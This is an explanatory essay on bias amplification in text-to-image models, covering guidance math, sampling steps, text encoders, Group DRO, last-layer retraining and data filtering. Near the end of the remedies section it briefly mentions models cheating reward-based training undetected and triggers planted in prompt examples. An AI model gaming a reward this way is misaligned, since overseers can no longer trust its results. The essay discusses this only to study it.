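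In *Fair Diffusion*, Friedrich, Brack and colleagues (2023) had earlier selected training images by how well each matched the prompt and concluded that Stable Diffusion amplifies bias. That method can find relevant images whose captions never name the occupation, but it doesn't address how people write captions.

### Training captions as prompts

Seshadri and colleagues also removed the mismatch by using the training captions as prompts, with ten images per caption. Average amplification fell to 0.68 points. About 60% of the captions state a gender, and for those the generated person matched it 98.4% of the time. This mostly shows that the model follows instructions, and it lowers the average. For the remaining captions, amplification was still small, at 2.05 points.

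Both figures are best read as lower bounds, which is how Seshadri and colleagues describe the experiment. A caption like "Muscular bearded athlete drinks water after good workout session" makes the person's gender clear without stating it, so the model has much less room to amplify bias than it would with a short prompt.

Small changes to a short prompt can also change whether the model amplifies or reduces the bias in its data. Women make up 27.6% of the lawyers in all training images whose captions mention a lawyer. Stable Diffusion 1.4 draws 8.0% women for "A portrait photo of a lawyer", 26.5% for a photo of a lawyer's face, 39.0% for a smiling lawyer and 47.7% for a lawyer at work. Compared with the training images, the model amplifies the skew by 19.6 points with the portrait prompt and reduces it by 20.1 points with the work prompt.

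### What guidance does to proportions

Classifier-free guidance, which strengthens the influence of the prompt, is the most likely way for sampling to add skew. To see why, let $p(x|c)$ be the probability of a picture $x$ given the prompt $c$, and let $p(x)$ be its probability with an empty prompt. The model's noise estimate is proportional to $-\nabla \log p$, where $\nabla \log p$ is the direction in which the noisy picture becomes more probable. Substituting this into the guidance formula, with weight $w$, gives

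$$(1+w)\,\nabla \log p(x|c) - w\,\nabla \log p(x) = \nabla \log \frac{p(x|c)^{1+w}}{p(x)^{w}}.$$

Guidance therefore appears to sample pictures in proportion to

$$p(x|c)\left(\frac{p(x|c)}{p(x)}\right)^{w}.$$

By Bayes' rule, the fraction in brackets is proportional to $p(c|x)$, the probability of the prompt $c$ given the picture $x$, so guidance favors pictures that strongly suggest the prompt.

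Now suppose there are only two possible pictures of a lawyer, a man and a woman. The odds of a man become

$$\text{odds}_{guided} = \frac{(\text{odds}_{prompt})^{1+w}}{(\text{odds}_{empty})^{w}}.$$

If 70% of lawyers are men, and men and women are equally common overall, the odds of a man are 7 to 3, or 2.33, with the prompt and 1 with an empty prompt. Guidance with a weight of 1 squares 2.33 to get 5.44, which raises the share of men to about 84%.

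Guidance exaggerates whatever distinguishes the prompt from the empty prompt, so it does not always increase the majority's share. If 70% of the people generated from an empty prompt were also men, the share of male lawyers would stay at 70%, and if 80% were men, it would fall to 58%.

Users normally see the guidance scale, which in most software equals $1+w$, so a scale of 1 means no guidance. The default scale is 7.5 ($w=6.5$) for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 4 ($w=3$) for FLUX.2, a recent open image generator.

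### Why the arithmetic is only a heuristic

Taken literally, the formula implies that a weight of 6.5 would raise the share of men from 70% to 99.8%. Real models usually shift much less, partly because an occupation can be pictured in far more than two ways. Some pictures of women suggest "lawyer" more strongly than others, and guidance favors those. The share of women therefore depends on how strongly pictures of women suggest "lawyer" on average and on how much that strength varies from picture to picture.

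The sampler also doesn't produce the distribution in the formula. It applies guidance at each of many noise levels, and adding noise to a distribution after raising it to a power gives a different result from adding the noise first. Bradley and Nakkiran (2024), in *Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector*, prove this with simple counterexamples. In one, the output is a single number, with a variance of 1 given the prompt and 2 without it. They compare DDPM, a sampler that adds fresh noise at each step, with DDIM, which does not.

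| Guidance weight | Variance predicted by the formula | Variance with DDPM | Variance with DDIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| 6.5 | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.01 |

The two samplers' results match without guidance but differ by a factor of 13 with strong guidance, where both give less varied output than the formula predicts.

The formula does not always understate the effect on proportions. Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance*, solve a case in which outputs with the prompt form several clusters and outputs without it form a single cloud between them. In this case, guidance pushes the clusters further apart, exaggerating their distinctive features, and concentrates the output around the image the model would produce from zero noise. The concentration has a limit, and Pfrommer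 and colleagues found the same limited effect in large pretrained image models.

Their solution can be applied to the lawyers by treating men and women as two well-separated clusters along a single feature. The share of men is then

$$\Phi\!\left(\sqrt{1+w}\;\Phi^{-1}(0.7)\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. This gives 77% for a weight of 1 and 92% for a weight of 6.5, well below the 84% and 99.8% from the odds formula. Both calculations predict that guidance favors men in this case, but the size of the effect depends on how the pictures are distributed, which nobody knows for a real model.

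### Experiments with guidance

*Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used colored digits to isolate the effect of guidance. Each digit stood for an occupation and its color for gender, and the share of red training examples ranged from 20% for one digit to 80% for another. Without guidance, the generated shares differed from the training shares by about two percentage points. The gap grew as guidance increased, with about two thirds of the change occurring between the two lowest settings.

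They also tried an older technique in which a separate classifier steers the image toward the requested digit. When they trained that classifier on data with the colors reversed, the same diffusion model shifted in the opposite direction. This is strong evidence that the guidance caused the shift.

Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2026), in *How I Met Your Bias*, obtained similar results with digits on colored backgrounds. In one training set, 90% of the digits had the background color assigned to their class. The model trained on it produced matching backgrounds more than 90% of the time with strong guidance, and less than 90% of the time with weak guidance and fewer sampling steps. The same trained model can therefore appear to amplify or reduce a skew, depending on the sampling settings.

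One of their results also shows that guidance can work against the majority. In a version with ten digits, most of the nines had a gray background, but under strong guidance none of them did. Gray is close to the average of all the colors, and guidance pushes images away from the average.

Kim and colleagues compared images generated with weak and strong guidance for 25 occupations, using four prompts for each. In FLUX.2, stronger guidance increased the share of men in 96% of the comparisons for occupations where most real workers are men, but increased the share of women in only 40% of those for occupations where most are women. In Stable Diffusion 3, the corresponding figures were 75% and 71%.

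The odds formula suggests an explanation for the asymmetry. Guidance should leave an occupation's gender mix unchanged when it matches that of the empty prompt. In FLUX.2, this balance point was at about 63% women, which implies that the empty prompt leans female. For an occupation with 55% women, which is below the balance point, the formula predicts that a guidance weight of 1 would reduce the share of women to 47%. To test this explanation, Kim and colleagues shifted the encoding of the empty prompt toward "male". The balance point moved to 50% and the asymmetry shrank. Adding more women to the training data could therefore produce a model whose guidance favors men. FLUX.2's training data is not public, so it is unclear whether this happened there.

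Guidance had a less consistent effect on race. In Stable Diffusion 3, it increased the share of the largest racial group for some occupations and reduced it for others.

Because of these effects, an audit at a single guidance setting can be misleading. Rahman and colleagues instead judge a model by its largest gap from the target across several settings. They start from the same noise at each setting so that only the guidance differs.

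### The number of sampling steps

A sampler can remove the noise in a few large steps or many small ones. Roos and colleagues gave Stable Diffusion 2.1 the prompt "A portrait photo of a lawyer" and varied the number of steps between 6 and 250. The share of men rose from 94.9% to 98.7% with more steps. Image quality, as scored by a model trained on human preferences, stopped improving well before the share of men stopped rising.

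Roos and colleagues did not estimate the share of men among comparable training images of lawyers, because matching captions to prompts is laborious. Their result therefore shows that the skew depends on the number of steps, but not that it exceeds the skew in the data. Wording also had a larger effect than the number of steps. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, replacing the portrait prompt with the work prompt raised the share of women by about 40 points, roughly ten times the change from varying the steps.

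The cause is uncertain. Roos and colleagues suggest that large steps introduce early errors that push some images toward rarer results. They also suggest that fresh noise during sampling gives an image more chances to switch to a common type. In their small models, the number of steps mattered only when the sampler added fresh noise. But the share of men among the generated lawyers rose even with a sampler that added no fresh noise, so the second explanation can't account for that result.

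In the digit experiments, fresh noise increased the skew when it was added while the background color was forming. It had little effect at the very start, before the color had emerged, or at the end, when only details remained.

### The text encoder

A skew could also enter through the text encoder, which developers often train on a different dataset. Kuchlous, Li and Wang (2024), in *Bias Begets Bias*, measured how close CLIP places an occupation to its "male" and "female" versions, on a scale where 1 means identical. The table combines their figures with those of Seshadri and colleagues for the ten occupations in both studies. A positive lean means the neutral term is closer to the male version.

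| Occupation | CLIP's lean toward male | Women in training images | Women in Stable Diffusion 1.4 images, face prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefighter | 0.052 | 14.6% | 1.6% |
| Chef | 0.036 | 28.0% | 7.0% |
| Architect | 0.033 | 31.4% | 4.2% |
| Professor | 0.018 | 28.2% | 7.8% |
| Doctor | 0.015 | 40.8% | 33.7% |
| Teacher | 0.015 | 63.0% | 75.8% |
| Librarian | 0.011 | 74.4% | 88.1% |
| Hairdresser | −0.007 | 79.2% | 97.0% |
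| Receptionist | −0.008 | 91.4% | 99.8% |
| Nurse | −0.022 | 88.8% | 100.0% |

CLIP's gender lean predicts almost perfectly how occupations rank by the share of women in generated images, but so does the share of women in the training images. CLIP also learned from web images and captions, so the two sources of skew largely overlap and a correlation cannot separate them. Doctors and teachers show that CLIP's lean cannot be the whole explanation. CLIP leans equally toward male for both, yet Stable Diffusion generates more than twice as many women for teachers as for doctors, as its training images would suggest.

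Some researchers attribute more of the bias to the text encoder. *FAIRT2V* (2026), a study of video generators, found that CLIP's encodings of neutral occupation prompts cluster by gender. When a prompt stated a gender, the videos consistently followed it. The study concludes that the text pathway is the primary source of demographic bias. *Embedding Arithmetic* (2026) reports that changing only the CLIP encoding is enough to steer the demographics of people in FLUX.1-dev's images, even though the model has a second text encoder.

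These experiments show that the text encoding can control gender, but not that it causes the default. A generator trained on neutral captions with mostly male pictures of engineers would learn to draw men even if the encoder had no gender associations, and it would still draw a woman when asked to. Separating the encoder's effect from the generator's would require training the same generator with different encoders. Seshadri and colleagues say that they cannot isolate the encoder's contribution, partly because CLIP's training data is not public.

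### Models that take no prompt

A model without a prompt has no text encoder, captions or classifier-free guidance, so any change in proportions between its training data and its generated images must come from the image generator or from how researchers label the images. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Analysis in Unconditional Image Generative Models*, trained such models on celebrity faces and photographs of clothes. They used one classifier to label both the real and the generated images, so that its errors would partly cancel out.

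The proportions barely changed for clear-cut attributes such as eyeglasses, hats and the dataset's "male" label. For the main diffusion model, they changed by an average of 0.71 percentage points on faces and 0.98 on clothes. The proportions for attributes that vary by degree, such as "young" or "smiling", changed more, by an average of 3.25 points on faces and 4.73 on clothes.

Much of this difference comes from the labels. Few faces lie close to the classifier's dividing line for eyeglasses, but many lie close to the line between young and not young, so a slight change in appearance moves many of them across it. A measured shift of three or four points in an attribute like youth may therefore reflect a small visual change rather than a missing group.

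Smaller diffusion models shifted the proportions more than the large one did. BigGAN, an older type of image generator, also shifted them more, even though its images scored about as well on quality as the large diffusion model's.

This is good evidence that diffusion training does not by itself greatly change how common a group is. But Zhang and colleagues measured the size of each change without its direction, so their averages do not show whether majorities grew. They also measured overall proportions, such as the share of men among all faces, while an occupational stereotype is a link between two attributes. The colored-digit experiment tests such a link directly, and its unguided model also stayed within about two points of its data.

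### Dividing up the skew

The table gives a rough breakdown for Stable Diffusion 1.4, based on the detailed results of Seshadri and colleagues. It shows the average distance from an even split, in percentage points, for the prompts with the least and the most unexplained amplification. The figures are approximate because the occupations that switch sides may differ slightly between comparisons.

| Part of the skew | "A photo of the face of a…" | "A portrait photo of a…" |
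|---|---|---|
| Present across all captions that mention the occupation | 22.6 | 23.4 |
| Additional skew in captions that resemble the prompt | 9.1 | 8.9 |
| Unexplained | 1.1 | 8.7 |
| **Total in generated images** | **32.8** | **41.0** |

The skew in the first two rows comes from the data, and the prompt determines which part of the data is relevant. These rows account for about 97% of the skew with the face prompt and 79% with the portrait prompt. Guidance, the number of steps, the text encoder, and differences between captions and prompts that the matching missed may explain some of the rest. Seshadri and colleagues used a single guidance setting, so we can't tell from their results how much each of these contributed.

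Sampling may matter more in newer models. When Kim and colleagues raised FLUX.2's guidance weight from 0 to 4, the share of women in an occupation varied by an average of 15.9 points, more than the entire unexplained part in Stable Diffusion 1.4. The choice between two ordinary settings matters less, because part of that range lies below the default weight of 3 and the share tends to change most at the lowest weights. Researchers can measure how much guidance changes FLUX.2's output, but without its training data they can't measure how closely the unguided model copies that data.

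## Why do the standard remedies for shortcuts not carry over?

The standard remedies for shortcuts rely on conditions that a dataset like Waterbirds meets and a large generator often does not. Some missing conditions, such as group labels, only make a remedy take more work to apply. It is harder to get around the fact that a neutral prompt has no single correct output and that pretraining rewards a model for copying the skew in its data. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, a survey, calls these remedies "not directly applicable" to large pretrained models. That is therefore right for copied skews but too strong for shortcuts that lead to wrong answers. Researchers have adapted some of the remedies to both problems.

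### Reweighting and Group DRO

The Waterbirds training set contains 3,498 landbirds on land, 1,057 waterbirds on water, 184 landbirds on water and only 56 waterbirds on land. Ordinary training minimizes the average loss, which the two large groups dominate. Reweighting multiplies each example's loss by a number inversely proportional to the size of its group, so that all four groups count equally. A waterbird on land then counts about 62 times as much as a landbird on land.

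Resampling has the same aim. Sagawa and colleagues drew training images from each group equally often, which raised worst-group accuracy from 63.7% to 88.0%. (The starting figure was 60.0% in their first experiment, but here they tried more training settings.) Discarding images until the groups are the same size leaves at most 224 of the 4,795 images, but it still reached 89.1% worst-group accuracy in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022). So few images are enough partly because the network had already learned from ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs.

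Equal weights do not guarantee equal accuracy, since some groups are harder to learn than others. On MultiNLI, the collection of sentence pairs, resampling lowered worst-group accuracy from 66.4% to 64.8%. Group distributionally robust optimization, or Group DRO, lets the weights follow the errors instead. Sagawa and colleagues replaced the average loss with the loss of the group where the model does worst:

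$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{g}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \hat{P}_g}\big[\ell(\theta;(x,y))\big]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, $\hat{P}_g$ for the training examples in group $g$, and $\ell$ for the loss on an input $x$ with label $y$. In practice, the algorithm keeps a running weight for each group, raises it when the group's loss is high, and scales the model's updates by that weight. Worst-group accuracy rose to 91.4% on Waterbirds and 77.7% on MultiNLI. Average accuracy on Waterbirds fell by 3.5 points.

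Group DRO fails if the network can memorize its training data, because the loss is then close to zero for every group and there is no worst group to improve. On CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs in which hair color correlates with gender, Group DRO with ordinary settings had the same accuracy on the worst group as standard training (41.1%). Its accuracy rose to 86.7% when a much stronger penalty on large weights kept the network from fitting every example.

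### Retraining the last layer

Kirichenko and colleagues found that a biased classifier has often learned the right feature anyway. They trained a network on a version of Waterbirds in which the background always matched the type of bird. It scored 38.4% on the worst group of ordinary test images, but 94% when they replaced the backgrounds with plain gray. The network could recognize the birds but gave the backgrounds too much weight in its final decision.

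One remedy keeps the trained network and replaces only its last layer, which turns features into a choice of label. The new layer is trained on a small set of images with equal numbers from each group. This raised worst-group accuracy on the standard Waterbirds data from 74.9% to 92.9%.

The remedy depends on the network having learned the right feature. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this with pictures that join a handwritten digit to a car or a truck. They could recover the vehicle accurately from the network's features when the digit was misleading in just 1% of training examples, but not when it was never misleading.

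### Invariant risk minimization

Invariant risk minimization (IRM) looks for features whose relation to the label stays the same in different "environments", such as countries or hospitals. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, give the example of cows, which might stand on green pasture in 80% of the pictures from one country and 90% of those from another. The shape of a cow is equally informative in both. The practical version of their method minimizes

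$$\sum_{e}\Big(R^e(\Phi) + \lambda\,\big\|\nabla_{w|w=1}\,R^e(w\cdot\Phi)\big\|^2\Big),$$

where $\Phi$ is the model, $R^e$ is its average loss in environment $e$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is high if the model could reduce its loss in one environment by making all its answers slightly more or less confident. A model that relies on grass should be more confident in the second country than in the first. No single level of confidence suits both, so it pays a penalty. A model that relies on shape avoids the penalty.

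Arjovsky and colleagues tested IRM on colored digits rather than Waterbirds. A later benchmark, *Change is Hard* (2023), found that IRM gave a modest improvement on Waterbirds. *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020) found that IRM did no better than ordinary training on the paper's own version of the colored digits.

| Remedy | Worst-group accuracy before | After | Source |
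|---|---|---|---|
| Resampling groups equally | 63.7% | 88.0% | Sagawa and colleagues |
| Group DRO | 63.7% | 91.4% | Sagawa and colleagues |
| Retraining the last layer | 74.9% | 92.9% | Kirichenko and colleagues |
| Invariant risk minimization | 69.1% | 74.5% | *Change is Hard* |

The starting points differ between studies, so the final scores are not directly comparable. In *Change is Hard*, Group DRO reached 78.6%, almost 13 points below the original result.

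### What the remedies assume

Waterbirds meets six conditions that make these results possible:

| Condition | How Waterbirds meets it |
|---|---|
| Each example has one fixed label | Every picture shows either a waterbird or a landbird |
| Somebody knows the spurious feature | The makers of the dataset chose the backgrounds |
| Group labels exist | The dataset records the bird and the background of every image |
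| Some examples are bias-conflicting | 240 of the 4,795 training images go against the pattern |
| Researchers can change the training run | The dataset is small enough to train on repeatedly |
| People agree on a test of success | Worst-group accuracy |

Not every remedy needs all six. Last-layer retraining requires the trained network but not the original training run, and it needs group labels only for the small balanced set. IRM does not require anyone to name the spurious feature, but it does require a label for the environment each example came from. Kirichenko and colleagues point out that nearly all methods that train without group labels still use group-labeled examples to choose their settings.

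### No single right answer

In a language model's training text, the label for each prediction is the token that came next. But other tokens can also be correct. After "The engineer said that", for example, the next word can be "he", "she" or "the". Similarly, many different images can correctly match a neutral prompt to an image generator.

An image generator needs the spurious feature for part of its task, whereas a bird classifier should ignore the background altogether. The generator needs the word "engineer" to choose the tools, clothes and workplace, and should ignore it only when choosing the person's gender. A remedy that reduces the influence of a whole feature, as last-layer retraining does with backgrounds, would therefore also remove information the generator needs.

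Worst-group accuracy has no direct equivalent for neutral prompts. Researchers have to use a reference distribution instead, and the sensible choice can vary by prompt. In *Multi-Group Proportional Representation for Text-to-Image Models*, Jung, Oesterling and colleagues (2025) give the example of a programmer of the ENIAC, an early computer whose six programmers were women. For this prompt, one existing debiasing method generated men and women almost equally often, which met the standard of equal shares but produced far too many men to be historically accurate.

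These objections don't apply to tasks with a right answer, such as extracting drug use from a hospital note or generating an image from a prompt that asks for a woman. For these tasks, the first and last conditions in the table hold, and the remaining obstacles are mostly practical.

### Finding the feature and labeling the groups

Researchers have to know about a shortcut before they can define groups around it. They found shortcuts in language models such as word overlap, sentence patterns and mentions of alcohol by testing for each one specifically. Some shortcuts arise only when a user writes a prompt, like the triggers that Tang and colleagues planted in worked examples, so no grouping of the training data could cover them.

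Software can do part of this work. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) uses a language model to propose surface patterns as short computer tests, such as whether a sentence contains "never". It keeps the patterns that correlate with a label in two separate parts of the data. A language model then edits the pattern out of each example while preserving the meaning, and the method checks whether the classifier's prediction changes. On sentence pairs, this confirmed that BERT relied on nine of ten patterns and RoBERTa, a similar model, on six.

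The same tests then supply group labels for last-layer retraining. On CivilComments, a dataset of online comments to be classified as toxic or not, retraining with these labels matched the 70.1% worst-group accuracy that Kirichenko and colleagues achieved with human labels. The need for human group labels is therefore a problem of cost, at least for text classifiers. Ravuru and Srivastava also ran the discovery step on preference data of the kind used in post-training, but did not debias a generator.

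Another approach is to train a model on many known shortcuts and hope that it learns to resist others. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) reports that this worked to some extent for models that answer questions about images. Fine-tuning on varied spurious correlations improved accuracy on unseen ones, but accuracy on ordinary images fell as the share of such examples rose.

A classifier can label the gender and race of people in an image generator's training pictures, but its errors matter more in small groups. Suppose 10% of the engineers are women and the classifier mislabels 2% of people. Of every 1,000 engineers, it would correctly label 98 women and wrongly label 18 men as women, so about one in six pictures in the "female engineer" group would show a man. Reweighting would give extra weight to those mistakes. They would not necessarily make the remedy fail, since Sagawa and colleagues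 found in supplementary experiments that Group DRO can still work when the groups are imperfect.

### How groups multiply

Waterbirds has four groups, and the main experiments of Sagawa and colleagues never use more than six. An image generator needs far more, even for a narrow set of prompts. Seshadri and colleagues studied 62 occupations. Shen, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Finetuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models for Fairness*, use two genders and four broad racial categories. Combining these gives

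$$62 \times 2 \times 4 = 496$$

groups. Dividing people into young and old makes 992. Jung and colleagues cite a case in which 27 attributes produce more than 7 billion combinations, so that measuring every group would take about as many pictures as there are people on Earth.

Many of these groups would be very small. Of the 500 training images of dietitians that Seshadri and colleagues sampled, 95.2% show women. The 24 images of men would average six per group if divided among four racial categories. The full dataset contains more images, but rare combinations would still be scarce. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) points out that giving a tiny group more weight does not make it more varied, so the model keeps training on images of the same few people.

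The error guarantee for Group DRO also weakens as the number of groups grows. For simple models with a convex loss, Sagawa and colleagues prove that their algorithm's error after $T$ steps is at most proportional to $m/\sqrt{T}$, where $m$ is the number of groups, ignoring a logarithmic factor. Going from 4 groups to 496 multiplies $m$ by 124, so keeping the same guarantee would take at least $124^2$, or about 15,000, times as many steps. This is a worst-case bound, and neural networks do not meet its conditions, so real training might need far fewer.

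Even 496 groups cover only prompts that name one of the 62 occupations. They do not cover prompts about couples, parties, front doors or "a mover helping with relocation", and a user can always describe a scene that nobody has listed. Requests to a language model are at least as varied. A story, a job reference and a medical summary can all contain stereotypes, but the relevant features differ in each.

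Developers do not have to treat every combination of attributes separately. Jung and colleagues compare only groups defined by a few attributes at a time, which makes measurement feasible but can miss a skew that affects only a narrower group. The large number of groups thus makes full measurement expensive, but a complete list for open-ended prompts is impossible on any budget.

### Exceptions and access to training

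Large web datasets usually contain some bias-conflicting examples, so this condition is easier to meet than most, except for rare combinations. Even among the engineers in Stable Diffusion's training data, about a fifth are women.

Shortcuts are harder to remove in reward-based training, because a successful cheat earns full reward. Group DRO gives more weight to groups with high loss, so it would not correct undetected cheating, where the loss is low. For Group DRO to help, developers would first have to build tasks in which the cheat fails.

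Reweighting, Group DRO and IRM all change how the whole model trains. Developers may have to repeat Group DRO's training several times to find good settings, which is affordable for a few thousand bird pictures but extremely expensive for a leading language model. Outsiders can't use these methods if the developer keeps the model and its data private. The developer could use them in principle, so the obstacles are cost and access.

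Large generators have one advantage over classifiers when trained with Group DRO. Sagawa and colleagues had to stop their classifiers from memorizing the training data before the method would work. A model of varied text can never predict every next word, so its loss stays above zero and Group DRO can keep giving more weight to the groups with the highest loss. Fine-tuning on a small dataset could bring memorization back.

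IRM needs data divided into environments. Arjovsky and colleagues warn that shuffling data from different sources destroys the information their method uses. Developers could record each web page's language, country or date and treat these as environments. That would help IRM remove correlations that vary between environments, such as a photographer's signature. But some stereotypes rest on correlations that are very stable. If most nurses are women in every country represented in the data, IRM has no basis for removing the link between nursing and women.

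### Why a balanced model has a higher loss

A deeper obstacle comes from the pretraining objective itself, which rewards a model for matching its data. A formula that Oren, Sagawa and colleagues (2019) use in *Distributionally Robust Language Modeling* shows what a departure from the data costs. If $p$ is the distribution of the data and $q$ is the model's, the average loss is

$$-\sum_x p(x)\log_2 q(x) = H(p) + D_{KL}(p\,\|\,q).$$

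The first term on the right, the entropy $H(p)$, is the uncertainty in the data, which no model can remove. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the extra loss from getting the proportions wrong. It is zero only if $q$ equals $p$, including the skew in $p$.

Suppose 90% of the engineers in the data are men, and consider only the loss on gender. A model that matches the data has an average loss of

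$$-0.9\log_2 0.9 - 0.1\log_2 0.1 \approx 0.47 \text{ bits per image.}$$

A model that draws men and women equally often gives each a probability of 0.5, so its loss is exactly 1 bit. It therefore pays about 0.53 bits per image for being balanced. Smaller departures from the data cost much less:

| Women among the engineers the model draws | Extra loss per image |
|---|---|
| 10% (matches the data) | 0 bits |
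| 20% | 0.05 bits |
| 30% | 0.17 bits |
| 40% | 0.33 bits |
| 50% | 0.53 bits |

A diffusion model's squared error is not measured in bits, so these figures do not apply to it directly. But the ideal result of its training is also a model that reproduces the distribution of its data.

In Waterbirds, a classifier that relies only on the background is left with about 0.29 bits of loss per image, while one that recognizes the birds can get close to zero, so the intended rule fits even the training data better. When a generator copies a skew from its training data, however, removing the skew makes the fit worse. More data and a larger model would help the generator match the 90% more exactly.

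The argument has two limits. First, it applies only to details the prompt doesn't specify. If captions that mention a woman nearly always accompany pictures of women, drawing a man for "a woman engineer" raises the loss. This error is closer to an ordinary shortcut, and training the model to follow prompts more accurately should reduce it.

Second, half a bit is very little compared with the thousands of bits needed to describe a whole picture, so a balanced model need not be noticeably worse at anything else. The loss argument explains why pretraining doesn't produce balance by itself, but it does not imply that balance is hard to add later.

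### What the classifier remedies would do to a generator

The loss argument doesn't apply to reweighting, which changes the data the model has to match. If each picture of a female engineer counts nine times, women and men carry equal weight, and a model minimizes its loss by drawing them equally often. Developers could also filter or rebalance the data before training.

But in a generator, the weights determine what the model draws. A weight of nine produces equal shares of men and women, and a weight of three would produce 25% women. In Waterbirds, by contrast, the weights help the classifier find a rule that was already correct, and the right label for each picture stays the same whatever the weights. Reweighting a generator's training data also makes the model copy whatever else the upweighted pictures have in common. If the few photographs of female engineers mostly show them smiling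 at the camera, the model would draw more women, still mostly smiling at the camera.

Group DRO has a further problem, because some groups are harder to predict than others for reasons unrelated to bias. Suppose a model draws men with probability $q$ and women with probability $1-q$, and has otherwise learned both groups perfectly. Let $c_m$ and $c_w$ be the number of bits needed to describe the rest of a picture of a man or a woman. The worst-group loss is lowest when the two groups' losses are equal:

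$$c_m - \log_2 q = c_w - \log_2(1-q), \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{1-q}{q} = 2^{\,c_w - c_m}.$$

If both kinds of picture are equally complex, the result is an even split. If pictures of women take one more bit to describe, the model should draw 67% women, and with three more bits, 89%. Real groups of pictures could easily differ by more than that, so the worst-group loss could push a generator toward an extreme split that nobody chose.

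Oren and colleagues met this problem in text when they trained a small language model on 90% news and 10% restaurant and business reviews. Applying a worst-case objective directly made the model concentrate almost entirely on difficult material, such as long news stories. To correct this, they subtracted an estimate of each topic's inherent difficulty from its loss. The news had raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how uncertain it is about the next word, from 32 to 43 on reviews. The corrected method removed 5.5 points of that increase.

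If the correction is perfect and the method protects each group fully, every group gets an equal share, so the target depends on how the groups are defined. Shen and colleagues combine white, Middle Eastern and Latino people into one of four racial categories, so equal shares would give these people 25% of the pictures in total. If they were instead three of seven separate categories, their combined share would be 43%.

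### Where the survey's claim goes too far

Pretraining alone does not prevent the standard remedies from working. The networks behind the Waterbirds results were all pretrained on ImageNet, and BERT was pretrained on books and Wikipedia. Last-layer retraining still raised BERT's worst-group accuracy from 65.9% to 74.7% on MultiNLI and from 55.6% to 70.1% on CivilComments. BERT is tiny by current standards, and these tasks have fixed labels, but developers could use the same method whenever a larger open model has to choose from a fixed set of answers.

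Steinmann and colleagues say elsewhere in their survey that it remains unclear how to handle shortcuts when developers pretrain a model on general data and then fine-tune it. This is easier to defend than the claim that the remedies do not apply. *FairSAM* (2025) is similarly cautious about fairness methods for generative models, and suggests adapting them by changing only a small part of the model.

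Such changes closely resemble last-layer retraining. Kirichenko and colleagues could leave most of the network unchanged because it had already learned to recognize birds. Image generators have often learned what they need, too. The ones Chakraborty and colleagues tested nearly always drew the gender requested in the prompt, so they could already draw women in these occupations. A remedy needs to change how often they do so when the prompt doesn't specify gender.

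Shen and colleagues did this for Stable Diffusion 1.5 by training only five "soft tokens", strings of numbers that act like extra words at the start of the prompt. They had the model generate pictures, labeled the people in them with a classifier, worked out the smallest set of changes needed to reach the target proportions, and trained the tokens to produce those changes. The average gap between the shares of men and women fell from 67 to 24 percentage points. The method doesn't need the pretraining data, the original training run or human labels for each picture.

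The resemblance is limited because Shen and colleagues had to specify the proportions they wanted, whereas a balanced set of bird pictures has correct labels. They also had to list occupations for training, although the effect carried over to others.

### Group-robust training on large generators

Researchers have begun to apply worst-group objectives to large generators, but mostly not to remove shortcuts. Panaganti, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, used one in reward-based training of three Qwen3 language models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. They sorted math problems into groups by how often the model had recently solved them, and gave more weight to groups with a high loss. Compared with standard training, this raised the share of problems solved at least once in eight attempts by about 10%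 in relative terms.

The experiment shows that a form of Group DRO can work on modern language models without group labels from people. But Panaganti and colleagues group problems by difficulty, which does not reveal whether the model relies on a shortcut. If the model solves a problem by using a misleading cue, the problem still counts as solved, so it would move into an easier group and training would probably focus on it less.

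A version for preference training comes closer to the original method. *FinRegQA-EU* (2026), a study of language models that answer questions about European financial regulation, describes a method by Ramesh and colleagues that minimizes the preference loss of the worst group. It gives more weight to groups with high losses and adjusts for group size so that small groups are not at a disadvantage. Like Group DRO, it needs predefined groups.

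Jung and colleagues train image generators to reduce the largest gap, across many groups, between the generated pictures and a reference distribution. They fine-tune the model with a small adapter instead of retraining it. Reducing only the largest gap at each step can make training cycle, with progress on gender lost when training shifts to race. To prevent this, they keep a record of recent pictures and recent worst groups, and reduce all of those gaps together. This greatly reduced the imbalance across gender, age and race for a handful of occupations. Because the objective compares proportions instead of losses, it also avoids putting more training effort into pictures that are merely complex.

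## Can the pretraining data be cleaned or rebalanced?

Developers can filter and rebalance pretraining data, and researchers have done so with a billion images and captions. Filters work on content that software can recognize, such as pornography, but they can add new skews. Many stereotypes come from the proportions among harmless examples, which these filters don't correct. Changing them requires rebalancing or rewriting the data, and someone usually has to specify which attributes to balance.

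### The filter on DALL-E 2's training images

OpenAI trained DALL-E 2 on hundreds of millions of captioned images from the internet. OpenAI's 2022 post *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* describes how the company first removed violent and sexual images. It collected a few hundred positive and negative examples of each category, trained classifiers on them, and had people label difficult images to improve the classifiers. It then set the filters to catch nearly all violent and sexual images, accepting many false alarms, because teaching a model something later is easier than making it forget. The filters removed about 5% of the data, and most of those images did not break OpenAI's rules.

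To test the filters, OpenAI trained one version of GLIDE, an earlier image generator, on filtered data and another on unfiltered data. For the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered model drew more men than women, and the filtered model drew almost only men. Filtering had also reduced the frequency of "woman" in the captions by 14%, but of "man" by only 6%. OpenAI suspected that the original images showed women in sexualized contexts more often than men, and that the classifiers might be biased as well.

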